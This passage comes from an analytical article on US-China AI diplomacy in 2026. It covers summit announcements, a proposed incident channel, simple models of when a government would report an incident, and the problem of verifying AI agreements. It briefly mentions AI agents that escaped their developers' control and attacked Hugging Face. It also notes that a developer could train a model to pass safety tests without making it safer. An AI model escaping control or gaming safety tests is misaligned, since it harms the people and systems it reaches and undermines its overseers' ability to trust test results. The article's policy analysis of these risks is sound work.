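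Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to put them up while the two countries were competing. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In the reported remarks, he spoke of promoting AI and improving its governance but did not mention a protocol.

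### The September agreement

Talks resumed in New York on 20 September, alongside negotiations on tariffs and rare earths. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected to discuss open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). After meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, he announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

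Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the summit late on the 25th, and the Chinese government followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments announced, in almost identical sentences, a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026".

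The two governments differed more over what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The disagreement is harmless, but it is a reason to be cautious when only American officials report that Xi has agreed to something.

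By then, the two sides had already held the first session of the new dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that it had taken place during their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He lead both the trade talks and the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry evidently did not count the Geneva talks, which diplomats led, when it called this session the first.

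This arrangement puts AI in front of officials who have direct access to both presidents. It also ties the subject to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may stop too, even if neither side's view of the terrorist threat has changed. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees a possible benefit. He told The Straits Times that easier deals on farm goods could build trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

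### What became of the protocol

After the summit, Bessent said future discussions could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He had gone further in May, when he promised such protocols.

In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

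Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards, Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted phrase could refer to military AI, to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, or to both.

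Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but said he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He did not say what the regulations would require. The table shows the status of each announcement in late November.

| Announcement | Who has confirmed it | What is known to have followed |
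|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors (May) | Bessent | By late September, a possible topic for future talks |
| Dialogue on AI (May and September) | Both governments, in separate statements | One session in September; unclear whether a separate November session took place |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments, in separate statements | No published definition of an incident at the time of the agreement |
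| Exchange of testing practices (November) | Bessent, as something he expected | Unclear |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent; Xinhua reported a general remark by Xi | No written statement from the talks included it |

The general dialogue most likely replaced the protocol before anyone wrote it. The governments may have a confidential text, but if so, Bessent had little reason to call such protocols a subject for future discussion. Chinese officials also did not publicly confirm his May promise when they confirmed the dialogue. They may have rejected the protocol, or Bessent may have announced an American idea before the two sides had discussed it in detail.

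### When a government would use the incident channel

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. If the channel covered only incidents such as an attack on the other country's power grid, a warning might come too late. The two countries might have to report thousands of ordinary intrusions if the definition were broad. The line is hard to draw in cases like the Hugging Face attack, which began as an incident between two American companies, although the same agents could have entered a Chinese network next.

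Even with a good definition, a government has to want to report. Suppose it learns that one of its companies has lost control of some AI agents, which may have broken into computers in the other country. Reporting this has a cost c, because it is embarrassing and reveals something about the company's technology. If the government stays silent, there is a probability r that the other side traces the agents and takes them for a deliberate attack, which would do damage L. Reporting is better when

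r × L > c.

If L is 20 and c is 3, the government should report an incident whenever the chance of discovery is above 15 percent. The channel should therefore work best for conspicuous incidents, which the victim would probably have noticed anyway.

It would work less well if a criminal group stole a model's weights. The rival government would see nothing until somebody used the copy, so r is low at first. Reporting the theft is also risky, so c is high. The warning tells a rival's intelligence service that the weights are in circulation and may be for sale. Yet an early warning could help the other country prepare for attacks neither government wants. The two governments could lower c by promising to keep warnings secret and not to use them as grounds for sanctions. They could also raise L for thefts by agreeing that a country that conceals one shares responsibility for the attacks that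 follow.

### Why agreement is difficult

Beijing suspects that safety talks are a way to hold it back. In the week before the New York meeting, China's Foreign Ministry rejected calls by American AI companies for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". American policy gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. The new limits on renting advanced chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that Bessent defended such restrictions in the same interview in which he described the understanding on military AI. When the United States proposes testing models, Chinese officials have to consider whether a poor result would lead to repairs or to another export control.

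The dispute over distillation makes technical exchanges even harder. An American laboratory that believes its rivals are copying its models will be reluctant to explain how its safeguards work, and a Chinese company may fear that anything it reveals will be used as evidence against it.

American leaders also disagree about what their lead in AI allows. Bessent has said the lead makes talks possible. When he announced the talks in May, he said the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry. This reasoning has some force, because a country that is comfortably ahead can slow down a little without losing its lead. But Trump drew the opposite conclusion after the September summit. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI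 safety channel*.

If talks depend on an American lead, they may end when China catches up. China also has a reason to wait, since it could negotiate better terms later. These problems are less of a threat to incident reporting than to limits on development, because reporting does not require either side to slow down.

The two governments also disagree about the role of the United Nations. Guo said in September that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the summit agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

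In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. Both cover only non-military uses, and neither can impose rules. The panel could still be useful to Washington and Beijing by assessing, for example, how much a model helps a novice with biological work. Either government could accept the panel's findings without appearing to accept the other government's.

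### The verification problem

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that the United States could not verify Chinese commitments. Inspections are the obvious remedy, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that help their government attack the country they are inspecting. An agreement is possible only if some form of inspection can reveal cheating without revealing too much that would help an attacker.

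After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors needed wide access to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. The same access could show the United States where to strike Iraq's leaders, which gave the Iraqi government a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had little left to hide. By contrast, the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles limited launchers, which each side could count from satellites without entering the other's territory.

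In an invented example, two states agree to limit the size of their AI training runs, and each values the agreement at 3 compared with a race. A state that secretly breaks the limit gains 4 if undetected and loses 6 if caught. The states can choose from three kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a secret run | Security cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and estimates of electricity use | 20% | 0 |
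| Chip counts and records of large training runs | 50% | 1 |
| Full access to buildings, staff and code | 90% | 5 |

If d is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

4 × (1 − d) < 6 × d, or d > 40 percent.

Satellite monitoring alone is too weak. Full access would be strong enough, but the security loss of 5 would exceed the agreement's value. Chip counts and records satisfy both conditions, so the two states can make a deal.

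If a successful secret run is worth 16 instead of 4, because it might bring a decisive military advantage, the chance of detection has to exceed 73 percent (16/22). Only full access meets that threshold, and neither state will accept it. But if both states feared a race enough to value the agreement at 6, they would accept even full access. Verification is therefore hardest when cheating brings a large advantage, but states that fear a race more will tolerate more inspection.

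AI agreements are difficult to verify without exposing secrets. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors who could examine the code might learn research methods, or find weaknesses that would help their government sabotage the project. Even a promise to keep models from terrorists would be difficult to verify safely. To check how well a laboratory guards its model weights, inspectors would have to study its locks, networks and staff procedures, and those details would also help a thief.

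Better technology could make more kinds of inspection possible. For instance, a chip might record how much computing it had done without revealing the program it ran. Each state would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chip or hidden a flaw in the recording software.

### Commitments that need little inspection

The risks of working with a rival depend heavily on the subject. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They find that researching verification methods and developing shared protocols may be suitable. Joint research on verification would also address the shortage of effective inspections that states would tolerate.

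The same test applies to the commitments the two governments have discussed, and to others that would make it harder for hostile actors to obtain dangerous models.

| Commitment | How the other side could check it | What the check would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Compare the report with traces in its own networks | Some server names and detection methods |
| Test models before release | Test the released model | Little, if both sides keep their most sensitive test questions secret |
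| Make commercial services refuse help with weapons | Use the service and ask | Nothing hidden from ordinary customers |
| Do not publish weights of models with an expert virologist's skills | Download and test published models | Nothing secret |
| Guard closed models' weights against theft | Inspect laboratories' security | How to steal the weights |
| Limit training runs | Inspect data centres and computing records | Research methods and targets for sabotage |

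Sacks's objection is strong against the last two commitments but much weaker against the middle three. The US government has already tested how readily a DeepSeek model answers malicious requests, without inspecting anything in China. The Chinese government would find it harder to test American models such as Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, so the US government would have to arrange access for Chinese testers. The testers could use a monitored account without receiving the model's weights.

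The United States and China can safely agree on when a developer should test a model, who should see the results and what should happen after a failure, but they should be more careful about sharing the tests themselves. Detailed test questions about making a pathogen more contagious could teach readers how to do it, and a developer who had the questions could train a model to pass without making it safer. Each government could keep its own questions private and exchange only the procedure and the overall result.

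Incident alerts carry less risk because the reporting government chooses what to reveal, but it can also leave out whatever embarrasses it. An alert lets the other side respond sooner but does not prevent a terrorist from downloading a model. Of the commitments in the table, a limit on publishing dangerous weights would do the most to prevent such downloads, and it would need no inspectors. The obstacle is mainly political, since both governments support open-weight development and would have to restrain their own companies.

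China's published guidance suggests that the two sides have more in common on this danger than their summit statements show. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, advises developers but is not itself law. The second version, from September 2025, warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The two governments could therefore begin by agreeing on a short list of biological tasks that no published model should be able to perform. Each could then test the other's published models against that list.
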